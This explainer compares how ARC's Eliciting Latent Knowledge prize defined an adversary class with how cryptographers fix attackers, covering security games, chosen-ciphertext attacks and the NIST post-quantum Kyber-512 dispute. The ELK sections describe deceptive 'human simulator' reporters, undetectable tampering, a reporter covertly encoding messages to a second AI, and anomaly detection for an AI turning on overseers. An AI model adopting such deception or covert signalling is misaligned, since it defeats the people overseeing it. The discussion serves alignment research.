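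*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* seeks a safeguard inexpensive enough to remove the economic incentive to build the riskier AI, but it doesn't specify how "similar" the costs must be. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says it matters a great deal whether an aligned AI costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, and he expects experiments to settle such figures. If one research group allowed the larger figure and another only the smaller, the second might rule out AI help when the first did not, even if both imagined exactly the same predictor. A comparison therefore has to hold this budget constant along with the adversary's capabilities.

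### The 2022 prize rules

At the start of 2022, ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. The rules, set out in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, collected the features that had defeated earlier strategies:

- The predictor's model of the world can differ so much from the human one that an honest translation is very complex.
- The human model is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large margin.
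- The predictor is arbitrarily large, and single variables in the human model depend on a fixed fraction of it, so honest translation can take any amount of computation.
- The human simulator can reason well enough at a far lower cost.
- In some situations, the AI can foresee what people will believe before it knows the truth.
- The predictor nevertheless has a short description, simpler than the human model by an arbitrarily large margin.
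- Some plans lead to tampering that the predictor foresees and people don't suspect.
- Afterwards, it may be impossible to discover the tampering by any further action, for example because a convincing simulation has replaced the camera's view.
- Some of these plans have nothing in common, as far as people can see, with plans that lead to detectable tampering.

ARC required a new strategy to work in a situation with all of these features, unless the entrant could show that some of them were impossible or could not occur together. The second and sixth features seem incompatible, since together they appear to make each model simpler than the other. They are compatible only if "simpler" means a smaller model in one case and a model with a shorter description in the other, as in the Game of Life.

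These rules come close to defining a shared adversary class. Every entrant faced the same published list, and a strategy earned at least $5,000 if the breaker would have to assume something new to defeat it. The breaker could still adapt to each strategy. ARC warned entrants to expect models that choose their answers purely to score well on the entrant's proposed training objective. ARC also set a kind of upper limit by advising entrants not to worry about predictors that had learned something more complicated than straightforward inference, such as searching for good plans themselves.

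However, the list could grow during the contest. ARC had already added features in response to four earlier proposals, which received between $1,000 and $5,000. If several entrants sent in similar ideas, ARC might publish a counterexample in the comments. All later entries then had to deal with it, so a strategy that would have won in January could fail in February.

### What "arbitrarily large" leaves open

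The rules don't limit how large the predictor can be, how far its concepts can be from human ones, or how hard honest translation can be. Suppose one strategy works for predictors with up to a billion variables and another for predictors with up to a quadrillion. Both fail under the rules, because the breaker can always choose a larger predictor. But the difference would matter to developers who expected to build an AI with a trillion variables, because only the second strategy would work for it.

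Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their sequence of molecules, atoms and fields must end somewhere, because the physical world has only finite complexity. Christiano had found a similar limit in *My research methodology*, when his story of an AI that simulates every atom proved inconsistent. In that story, the AI can read its training data off the simulated computer that stores it. Facts about how atoms make up people or diamonds would make its model longer without improving any prediction, so a search for the best model leaves them out. Imitative generalisation therefore produces something that people cannot use.

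The difficulty remained in the revised story, because an AI that reasons less precisely but still uses alien concepts has just as little reason to learn how those concepts relate to diamonds. Christiano had used an impossibly powerful AI to make an argument that a weaker one could support. Discovering this removed the most extreme predictor from the class, but did not specify how large the remaining predictors could be. His method allows a firmer limit. When a failure story conflicts with a belief about the world that alignment might reasonably rely on, he may adopt that belief as an explicit assumption and discard every story that violates it.

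### How the contest changed the list

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records that an early round of judging covered 30 proposals from 25 people, and that eight people shared $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists a final count of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for an unfamiliar strategy that was sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break.

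The published list affected the judging. Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. A bad reporter can still earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. This counterexample required no new assumption, because the list already allowed the simulator to need much less computation than honest reporting. The best of these proposals received only an honourable mention.

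To defeat the prizewinning proposals, ARC had to assume a less convenient AI or world. The most popular winning idea was to train a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could pass information to the second AI by varying its wording, and ARC regards this as possible in practically any world. Better versions restricted the wording and checked that the answers were consistent. ARC countered these by supposing that the world contains details the reporter can invent without contradicting anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and that the reporter can use these inventions as a code. ARC considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced ARC to make it.

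Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. For example, a robber might raise a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the movement falls between two frames. An honest reporter gives much the same answer each time, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC replied with a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but completely changes the world it describes. Other entrants wanted the reporter to look at only a small, fixed part of the predictor. ARC answered with a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an unpredictable order, so nobody can say in advance where a given fact will be.

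Other proposals involved training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, in the hope that an honest reporter would need only a small update at each step. ARC assumed that a predictor can acquire a second, quite different way of predicting the world. This may have little influence at first, but an honest reporter has to learn a whole new translation for it immediately, and simulating a human may be easier. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, among others, suggested compressing the predictor's state until it could be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what people would believe. ARC thought that the human simulator itself might provide the best compression, but was unsure whether this was computationally feasible. It described the claim that this could be done with little computation as a further pessimistic assumption.

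The adversary class therefore did change, and it is less clear that one AI could have both the old and the new features. The Game of Life predictor showed that an AI can be huge and still simple to describe. But its knowledge has an orderly layout, with each fact tied to a region of the grid, and ARC had to give up that kind of layout to defeat reporters that look at a fixed part of the predictor. A short program could perhaps generate a vast and disorderly list of claims. The earlier report gave a worked example of a predictor that was both huge and simple, but the results don't include one for a simple predictor with disorderly knowledge.

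Alignment Research Center staff also acknowledged that their standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that many decisions were close. Some counterexamples had the same structure as one already on the list but were not technically the same, so it was unclear whether they counted as new. A prize was therefore only a rough sign that a strategy had withstood the original class, and strategies without a prize may still have had good ideas.

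The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since focused on a different approach, developed from an idea that the 2021 report singled out as the most exciting. Two reporters may give equally consistent answers for different reasons. An honest reporter is consistent because the predictor's knowledge is consistent, whereas a human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that people will believe. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example to examine how to distinguish a diamond that really stays in place from one that only appears to. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, discussed this work with Filan (2023). The aim is to detect unusual activity inside a network, as a possible warning that the AI is about to turn on its overseers. This requires a mathematical definition of "unusual". *Returning to ARC*, a statement by the centre's returning executive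 director, gives the current goal as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect and correct misalignment. ARC has also studied hidden triggers in models, in formal work that fixes the attacker's and defender's capabilities from the start.

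## How do cryptographers fix the attacker before they compare schemes?

Cryptographers begin by specifying what the attacker knows. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In the modern version, given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), security must lie only in the choice of key, and designers should assume that everything else, including the algorithm, is public. Kerckhoffs included this requirement because many people in an army held the same code books, and any of them might lose one in battle. A key is much easier to replace than a whole system.

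Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He acknowledged that codebreakers often don't, but considered the assumption safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably find out. He added that it clearly defines what the opponent knows. This helps with comparisons, because no cipher can look better than another merely because its critics knew less about it.

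Cryptographers also have to decide how much the attacker can compute. Shannon considered an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and proved that perfect secrecy against such an enemy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of a matching secret key can decrypt. An attacker with unlimited time could break every such scheme by trying secret keys until one matched the public key, so comparing these schemes requires a limit on the attacker's computation.

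### A security game

Modern definitions of security take the form of a game. The best-known one, indistinguishability, is due to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, and tests whether an attacker can learn anything about an encrypted message apart from its length:

1. A referee generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length and submits them.
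3. The referee tosses a coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it and hands over the result, the challenge ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it contains.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time, so cryptographers measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is twice the probability of winning, minus one. A blind guesser has an advantage of 0, an attacker who wins three times in four has 0.5, and one who always wins has 1.

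Even this simple game rules out some schemes. If a scheme always encrypts a given message in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the challenge. A secure scheme therefore has to add randomness.

The limit on computing depends on a security parameter, *k*, which is roughly the length of the key. The attacker's running time may grow no faster than some polynomial in *k*, such as *k*³. A scheme is secure if every attacker within this limit has a negligible advantage, meaning that as *k* grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/*k*, 1/*k*², 1/*k*³ and so on for every higher power of *k*. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, but 1/*k*¹⁰ is not.

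"Every attacker" includes those who use methods nobody has invented yet and those who designed their method for this particular scheme. Oded Goldreich (2006) argues in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that designers can justify assumptions about an adversary's computational abilities but not about its strategy, because attackers usually do something the designer did not foresee.

Nobody can test every attacker, so cryptographers use a proof called a reduction. They show how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers. If that problem is as hard as they believe, no successful attacker exists. The builder-breaker game has no comparable proof, so a strategy that survives it has only withstood the counterexamples that someone thought of.

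### Two goals and three attacks

By the late 1990s, cryptographers had several definitions of secure public-key encryption, and it wasn't obvious which were stronger. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) organised them by pairing each of two goals with each of three attacks.

The two goals are indistinguishability (IND) and non-malleability (NM). Non-malleability means that an attacker can't turn a ciphertext into another one whose message is related to the original. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, it prevents a rival from turning an encrypted bid into one that is a dollar higher, which might otherwise be possible even if the rival couldn't read the bid.

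The attacks differ in how much decryption the attacker can obtain:

- In a chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), the attacker has only the public key, and can encrypt any message with it.
- In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA1), the attacker can also have any ciphertexts decrypted, but only before receiving the challenge. Cryptographers sometimes call this a lunchtime attack.
- In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA2), the attacker can go on requesting decryptions after receiving the challenge, and may submit anything except the challenge itself.

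All three attackers are limited to polynomial-time computation, so the attacks differ only in access. Combining each goal with each attack gives six notions of security, and Bellare and colleagues worked out how each notion relates to the others.

| A scheme that meets... | ...must also meet |
|---|---|
| IND-CPA | none of the others |
| IND-CCA1 | IND-CPA |
| NM-CPA | IND-CPA |
| NM-CCA1 | NM-CPA, IND-CCA1, IND-CPA |
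| IND-CCA2 | all the others |
| NM-CCA2 | all the others |

Some of these implications are immediate, since a scheme that withstands an attacker with more access also withstands one with less, but others need an argument. Non-malleability implies indistinguishability under the same attack, because an attacker who can tell which message a ciphertext contains can encrypt a related message, such as the same one with every bit flipped. Under adaptive attack the converse also holds, because an attacker who could turn the challenge into a related ciphertext could have that ciphertext decrypted and learn something about the challenge.

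Where the table shows no implication, Bellare and colleagues prove a separation, meaning that some scheme meets one notion and fails the other. (They assume only that some scheme meets the first notion, since otherwise there would be nothing to prove.) In each case they start with a sound scheme and add a flaw that only the right kind of attacker can exploit:

- **IND-CCA1 does not imply NM-CPA.** The altered scheme encrypts each message twice, once as it is and once with every bit flipped, and ignores the second half when decrypting. An attacker who swaps the halves gets a valid encryption of the flipped message without learning anything about it.
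- **NM-CPA does not imply IND-CCA1.** The altered decryption routine returns a random password when someone submits a certain public string, and returns the secret key when someone submits the password. This is harmless until an attacker can request decryptions, and then two requests are enough.
- **NM-CCA1 does not imply NM-CCA2.** The altered routine issues a tag for any ciphertext, and will decrypt a repackaged copy of that ciphertext if the right tag is attached. An attacker needs the tag for the challenge, and can't ask for it before seeing the challenge.

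No sensible designer would build these schemes, but they show which inferences are invalid. Suppose one team proves that its scheme meets IND-CCA1 and another proves that its scheme meets NM-CPA. Neither notion implies the other, so the two proofs don't show which scheme is better, just as the counterexamples to P and Q didn't. Each scheme may well meet the other notion too, but someone would have to prove it.

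By contrast, when one notion implies another, a scheme proved to meet the first also meets the second. Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup had recently proved that their efficient scheme meets IND-CCA2, so it is also non-malleable under adaptive attack. Since IND-CCA2 implies all the other notions, Bellare and colleagues suggested that "chosen-ciphertext attack" should in future mean the adaptive kind.

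The order becomes more complicated when the number of decryptions matters. Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, separately count the decryptions an attacker can request before and after the challenge. They prove that neither kind of request can replace the other, even though the attacker can base later requests on the challenge. For example, they can construct a scheme that withstands an attacker who makes two requests before the challenge and any feasible number after it, or any feasible number before and three after, but fails against one who makes three before and four after. The attacker needs all three early requests to uncover a special message, which it submits as one of the two candidates, and all four later requests to learn whether the challenge contains that message.

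### An attack on ElGamal

ElGamal encryption, a widely taught public-key scheme, shows how much a scheme's security depends on the attacker's access. It computes powers of a fixed number, here 2, and keeps only the remainders after division by a prime, here 23.

1. The recipient picks a secret exponent, 6, and publishes 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18.
2. To send the message 4, the sender picks a random exponent, 3, and computes 2³ = 8. The sender also raises the public number 18 to the power 3, which leaves 13. This is the mask. Multiplying the message by the mask gives 52, which leaves 6, so the ciphertext is (8, 6).
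3. The recipient raises 8 to the secret power 6, which also leaves 13, and so recovers the mask. The message is the number that leaves 6 when multiplied by 13, which is 4.

Suppose an attacker in the indistinguishability game submits the messages 4 and 9 and receives the challenge (8, 6). The attacker doubles the second number and asks for the decryption of (8, 12). The rules of an adaptive attack allow this because (8, 12) is not the challenge. The answer is 8, which is twice 4, so the challenge contained 4. If it had contained 9, the answer would have been 18. This attacker wins every time, whatever the key length, and so has an advantage of 1.

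With a prime as small as 23, anyone could find the secret exponent by trial and error. But with suitable large numbers, ElGamal meets IND-CPA, as long as no efficient method can tell the mask from a random number (the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption). It fails NM-CPA whatever the size of the numbers, because an attacker can double the hidden message without decrypting it. Researchers who considered only indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack would rate ElGamal equal to Cramer and Shoup's scheme. They would see a difference if they also required non-malleability, or let the attacker request decryptions after seeing the challenge.

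### Was the stronger attacker realistic?

The definition assumes an attacker who can decrypt anything except the one message they want. Bellare and colleagues argued that something very like this happens when computers use encryption to agree on a session key, though they admitted that the definition looks artificial if taken too literally. In the same year, Daniel Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* showed how to carry out such an attack on SSL, which then protected web traffic.

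To open an SSL connection, a browser could choose a random secret, encrypt it with the server's public RSA key and send it. The PKCS #1 standard required the data to begin with two fixed bytes, 00 and 02, followed by padding. If the server decrypted a message and found the wrong format, it returned an error, so the sender could tell whether the decrypted text had the correct format.

RSA has a weakness much like ElGamal's. An attacker can alter an intercepted ciphertext so that the hidden message is multiplied by any chosen number. Bleichenbacher's attacker sends the server many of these altered ciphertexts, each with a different multiplier. Most produce an error. When one doesn't, the attacker knows that the multiplied message begins with 00 and 02 and so lies in a narrow range, which rules out most values of the original. Finding the first few acceptable multipliers takes most of the work.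 After that, the attacker can halve the remaining range in about a dozen attempts or fewer, and continues until only one value is left.

Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would need about a million altered ciphertexts for a 1,024-bit key. In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys against a simulated server, it took between 300,000 and 2 million. Another cryptographer, Hal Finney, checked three real SSL servers and found that two leaked enough information for the attack to work.

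The real attacker was weaker than the one in the definition, because the servers leaked only one bit per ciphertext, not the whole decrypted message. A scheme that withstands an attacker who sees complete decryptions also withstands one who learns a single bit of each, so a scheme that met IND-CCA2 would have been safe from this leak. A proof against chosen-plaintext attack alone would have given no such protection. According to *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022), the protocol's designers finally closed off this line of attack in TLS 1.3 by removing RSA key exchange.

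### Putting numbers on the attacker

Limiting attackers to polynomial time is convenient for proving theorems, but it tells us little about how secure any particular key is. An attack that takes *k*² steps and one that takes *k*⁵⁰ steps are both polynomial, and an attacker's advantage can become negligible as keys get longer but still be large at the key length people use. Goldreich calls the polynomial limit a useful convention that the theory doesn't depend on, and notes that explicit limits on resources also show how much security is lost at each step of a proof.

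Concrete security uses such limits. In Phan and Pointcheval's version, a scheme is (*t*, *ε*)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most time *t* has an advantage greater than *ε*. They also limit the number of decryption requests the attacker can make before and after the challenge. A full statement might be that no attacker who runs for at most 2⁸⁰ steps and makes at most a thousand requests at each stage has an advantage greater than 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one in a trillion.

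Stating the numbers makes some comparisons harder, because one scheme's proof may cover a longer running time while another's gives a smaller advantage. Researchers can then fix the running time and the number of requests and compare the attacker's proven advantage against each scheme. But a proof gives only an upper limit on that advantage, so a scheme with a higher limit may be just as secure and have a looser proof.

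The numbers also depend on how many people use the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, point out that the classic definitions assumed a single user. An attacker may target *n* users at once for about the same effort, and the chance of breaking into at least one account can then be *n* times as high. If the risk to each user is one in a trillion, an attack on a billion users could succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Two schemes with equal figures for a single user may therefore protect a whole population differently.

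### What if the model is wrong?

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, have criticised security proofs since 2004. That year, they argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces misleading papers. One of their main complaints is that a proof covers only the attacker it describes, and real attackers may be able to do more.

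The history of TLS, SSL's successor, is one of their examples. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined encryption with an integrity check was secure, but his model left out the padding. Two years later, other researchers recovered parts of messages by finding out, possibly from response times, whether a server had rejected a message for bad padding or for a failed integrity check. The designers changed the protocol to hide the difference. In 2011, Kenneth Paterson and colleagues proved a new result about the revised version, assuming that attackers can't tell why a server has rejected a message. In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson broke that version by measuring the small timing differences that remained.

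Bluetooth had a similar problem. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for one of the methods Bluetooth devices use to agree on a key. Each device sends the other the two coordinates of a point on a curve, and the owner checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. In Lindell's model this number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in the real protocol it depended only on the first. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could replace the second coordinate with zero without changing the number on either screen. A quarter of the time, both devices would end up with a key that the attacker knew.

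Goldreich had replied to the early criticism in 2006, calling it "utterly wrong". In his view, when someone breaks a scheme that has a valid proof, the definition of security is at fault, not the use of proofs. He argued that schemes based on intuition had failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis. He also defended contrived counterexamples, like the altered schemes that separate the six notions. He wrote that a weakness that looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another, and that unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks had once seemed contrived but later harmed real systems.

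The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force authors to be precise, and that they rule out whole categories of attack, letting testers concentrate on the rest. They agree with the cryptographer Jonathan Katz that rejecting proofs for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". Goldreich, for his part, wanted to abolish one popular model, in which a hash function (a procedure that scrambles data into a short code) behaves as if its outputs were perfectly random. He thought too many people mistook a proof in this model for evidence about real systems.

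When a model proves inadequate, Goldreich recommends writing a better definition. Koblitz and Menezes doubt that this can work for side channels, such as timing, power consumption and error messages. Some researchers have tried to model these by assuming that an attacker learns at most a certain share of the secret key, perhaps half. But how much a device leaks depends on its construction and on how close the attacker can get, so nobody can guarantee that the limit will hold. Koblitz and Menezes prefer practical countermeasures, together with extra checks that no proof requires but that may stop an unforeseen attack.

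The TLS case supports both positions. The 2011 proof did not protect users from the timing attack, but Paterson and colleagues had warned that the proof might not apply if attackers could learn why a server had rejected a message. Anyone who read that warning could see the limits of the guarantee. The Bluetooth mistake was harder to notice because the model differed from the real protocol in a detail that looked like a harmless simplification.

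A shared definition makes the comparison between two schemes fair only for the attackers it covers. Koblitz and Menezes warn that designers sometimes complicate a protocol to make a proof work, and that this can open new side channels. The scheme with the stronger theorem may then be easier to break in practice.

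## How is an attacker's effort measured so that unlike schemes can be ranked?

Concrete security limits an attacker to a stated number of steps. But attacks on schemes built from different mathematics take different kinds of steps, so ranking the schemes requires a common unit. NIST needed one for the competition it opened in 2016 to find public-key schemes that could withstand quantum computers.

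### Five categories of effort

NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* first fixed the attacker's goal and access. Schemes for general use had to meet IND-CCA2, and analysts could assume that the attacker obtains at most 2⁶⁴ decryptions. NIST then defined five categories of strength, each by the effort needed to attack an existing standard. The reference attack is a search for either the secret key of the AES cipher or a collision, meaning two inputs for which a hash function gives the same output. NIST defined the categories partly to make performance comparisons meaningful, since a scheme can be faster than another because it is less secure.

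| Category | Reference attack | Classical gates | Quantum gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key search, AES-128 | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹⁷⁰/MAXDEPTH |
| 2 | collision, 256-bit hash | 2¹⁴⁶ | not given |
| 3 | key search, AES-192 | 2²⁰⁷ | 2²³³/MAXDEPTH |
| 4 | collision, 384-bit hash | 2²¹⁰ | not given |
| 5 | key search, AES-256 | 2²⁷² | 2²⁹⁸/MAXDEPTH |

A gate is an elementary operation on a few bits. AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the classical figure for category 1 works out to 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) gates to test each key.

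The quantum figure depends on how long a computation can run. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about 2⁶⁴ steps to find one key among 2¹²⁸, but it has to take them one after another. An attacker who must finish in half the time needs four machines, each of which searches a quarter of the keys in half as many steps. Four machines running for half as long do twice the work, so the total number of gates doubles whenever the time limit halves. NIST calls this limit MAXDEPTH and suggested a range of plausible values:

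| MAXDEPTH | Roughly how long that is | Quantum gates to break AES-128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ | a year on the quantum computers then envisioned | 2¹³⁰ |
| 2⁶⁴ | a decade on classical hardware | 2¹⁰⁶ |
| 2⁹⁶ | a millennium on atom-sized quantum components | 2⁷⁴ |

These figures are all below 2¹⁴³, but NIST noted that a quantum gate might take billions or trillions of times the resources of a classical one. If the ratio is a billion (about 2³⁰), the first row's attack is equivalent to 2¹⁶⁰ classical gates, which is worse than an ordinary search, and the second row's is equivalent to 2¹³⁶, which is better. If the ratio is a trillion, the second attack is also worse than an ordinary search.

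NIST handled this uncertainty by requiring that breaking a scheme take at least as much effort as the category's reference attack, under every measure of effort NIST considered potentially relevant. Designers therefore could not qualify for a category by choosing the measure that suited their scheme.

### The dispute over Kyber-512

In 2022, NIST chose the encryption scheme Kyber, which it later standardised as ML-KEM. The smallest version, Kyber-512, was meant for category 1. Kyber relies on lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker can break it by finding unusually short steps between points. The leading method, sieving, stores a list of steps and combines pairs of them to make shorter ones. This takes an enormous amount of memory, whereas searching for an AES key takes almost none. How Kyber-512 compares with AES-128 therefore depends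 on whether reading from memory counts towards the attacker's effort.

In April 2022, the Israeli group MATZOV estimated that an attack on Kyber-512 would take 2¹³⁷ bit operations, 64 times fewer than the 2¹⁴³ for AES-128. This estimate did not count the work of accessing memory. Writing for NIST in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, Moody (2022) acknowledged that Kyber-512 might fall slightly short by gate count, but judged that it met category 1 in realistic models that count memory. His colleague Ray Perlner said that Kyber-512 needed another 6 bits of security, where each bit doubles the attacker's work, and that estimates by two competing teams suggested memory access added 20 to 40 bits.

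The larger number came from the designers of NTRU Prime, a rival lattice scheme. They counted each access to one bit in a memory of *N* bits as √*N*/32 bit operations, as Daniel Bernstein, one of the designers, explained in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* (2022). With 2⁹⁰ bits of memory, each access would count as 2⁴⁰ bit operations.

In 2020, Bernstein had argued in *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT* that Kyber-512 would miss category 1 under the rules if the attack took too few classical gates, however much memory it needed. He thought free memory was an absurd assumption and had opposed it before the competition began, but he considered NIST bound by it until NIST withdrew it. NIST had also set conditions for any replacement measure, including that analysts should have optimised attacks for it as thoroughly as for gate counts. The discussion thread *NIST's criteria for attack-cost metrics* includes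 a demand for documents showing that NIST's use of memory costs met these conditions.

Bernstein's *Re* (October 2023), a message to NIST's public mailing list, accused NIST of a serious miscalculation. The alleged error was multiplying two quantities that should be added, as in this invented example. Suppose an attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, each requiring 2²⁰ units of effort for computation and 2³⁰ for memory access. The total is 2¹⁰⁰ × (2²⁰ + 2³⁰), or just over 2¹³⁰. Multiplying the two figures for a round instead of adding them would give 2¹⁵⁰, about a million times too much.

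For Kyber-512, Bernstein started from the designers' 2020 estimates of 2¹¹⁸ rounds and 2¹⁵¹ bit operations. Adding 40 bits to the estimate of bit operations would give 2¹⁹¹. When he applied NTRU Prime's method to Kyber-512, he got only 2¹⁵⁴. Attacks had also improved since 2020.

Perlner denied that NIST had made an arithmetic error. The 2¹⁵¹ figure included overheads, such as having to repeat the search for short steps, that the 2¹⁵⁴ figure left out. Repeating a search also repeats its memory accesses, so these overheads multiply the effort of accessing memory too. He compared 2¹⁵⁴ with 2¹¹⁸, which left out the same overheads, and got a difference of 36 bits, or "about 40". Christopher Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, agreed with him and called Bernstein's central claim "categorically incorrect".

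Both sides were partly right. Extra rounds multiply the effort that memory requires, but extra computation within a round does not, and the gap between 2¹¹⁸ and 2¹⁵¹ includes both. Perlner was confident that the right total was well above 2¹⁵⁴, but he did not endorse 2¹⁹¹ and said that NIST had not done the full analysis.

That December, Bernstein (2023) pressed NIST again in *Structure of memory access in sieving*, and John Schanck, who had helped design Kyber, replied. Schanck faulted NIST's higher estimate for a different reason. The estimate added the effort of memory access to a version of the attack designed as if memory access took no effort. An attacker adapts to the effort each operation takes as well as to the scheme, and so would reorganise the attack to use memory more efficiently. Schanck had made the same mistake in a blog post, and correcting it reduced his own estimate from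 2¹⁵² to 2¹⁴².

Schanck's software estimated that moving data in one part of the attack would take between 2¹³³ operations, if a single processor held the whole memory, and 2¹⁵⁹, if 2⁹⁷ processors each held one bit of it. These figures leave out computation, so they can't be compared directly with 2¹⁴³. Schanck saw nothing in them to suggest that Kyber-512 was easier to break than AES-128, and he didn't think NIST's conclusion had depended on the disputed 40 bits.

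### Did the competitors face the same attacker?

Bernstein also accused NIST of treating competitors unevenly. NTRU, another lattice scheme, had a small version called NTRU-509, with shorter keys and ciphertexts than Kyber-512. Its designers placed it in category 1 only if memory access counted toward the attacker's effort. In its 2022 selection report, NIST used the designers' classification that didn't count memory access, saying this allowed a more direct comparison with the other finalists, and left NTRU-509 out of the performance figures. Later that year, NIST defended Kyber-512's place in category 1 by counting memory access.

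| Memory access | Kyber-512 | NTRU-509 |
|---|---|---|
| free | slightly below category 1, on MATZOV's estimate | below category 1 |
| charged for | category 1, according to NIST | category 1, according to its designers |

NIST replied that the report only reflected the categories the submitters had claimed. But NTRU's designers had given two classifications, and NIST used the less favourable one. On the estimates in the table, both schemes pass or both fail when judged by the same rule. Kyber-512 ranks above NTRU-509 only if memory counts towards the attacker's effort for Kyber-512 but not for NTRU-509.

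Even so, NTRU-509 may not have belonged in category 1. Kyber-512 is somewhat harder to attack by most estimates, so applying the same rule to both might still have put them in different categories. NTRU's designers had also warned that they would revise the categories they had assigned by counting memory as part of the attacker's effort if a conjectured improvement to sieving proved real, and Bernstein himself argued in December 2023 that it had.

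Nobody in these exchanges claimed that Kyber-512 could be broken in practice. John Mattsson of Ericsson thought it made no practical difference whether the scheme was slightly stronger or weaker than AES-128, and valued it because its shorter keys and ciphertexts leave more room for other data in the same network packet. NIST had recommended the category 3 version as the default, but it also standardised Kyber-512 in 2024. Exactly how much effort an attack would take remained in dispute, which matters little to someone choosing a safe scheme but can decide a ranking when two competitors are close to the same threshold.

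### Free precomputation

An attacker may also do some of the work in advance. The usual definition of concrete security requires that no attack exist within a certain running time. It doesn't count the effort of finding the attack or calculating any tables built into it.

In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013), Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange show how much this omission matters. One example is P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The ordinary attack on a P-256 key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. But someone could first build a table with roughly 2⁸⁵ entries, which would take about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, and then break each key in about 2⁸⁵ steps. Because an attack that takes 2⁸⁵ steps exists, P-256 falls far short of 2¹²⁸ security by the usual definition. But building the table would take about four trillion times as many steps as breaking one key in the ordinary way, so nobody would do it for a single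 key. Bernstein and Lange stress that such attacks pose no risk to users, and regard them as evidence that the definition describes real attackers badly.

Ignoring precomputation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the best attack on another scheme takes 2¹²⁰ steps and no table speeds it up. P-256 is stronger than that scheme if the measure of effort includes precomputation, and much weaker if it doesn't. Bernstein and Lange consider several ways to repair the definition. One is to count the amount of hardware an attack occupies as well as its running time, so that using a huge table greatly increases the measured effort. Another is to consider only attacks that somebody knows how to write down.

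A limit on an AI's computation would raise the same question, because training is a kind of precomputation. An AI that can do little hidden reasoning during a task might still use a strategy it learned in training.

### When someone finds a better attack

A fixed budget doesn't guarantee that anyone has found the best attack within it. In early July 2022, NIST kept SIKE, a scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, in its competition for further study. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that used a theorem from 1997 to exploit extra information in SIKE's public messages. It broke the version meant for category 1 in about an hour on a single processor core, and the version meant for category 5 in less than a day. An hour on one core is about 2⁴³ processor cycles, whereas breaking a category 1 scheme was supposed to take 2¹⁴³ gates. SIKE was already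 this weak when NIST kept it, but the attack had not yet been published.

AI systems now find such attacks too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also reported a new attack on a shortened version of AES. That attack does not affect full AES, but a faster attack on full AES would lower the thresholds for categories 1, 3 and 5, so a scheme could qualify without having become any stronger.

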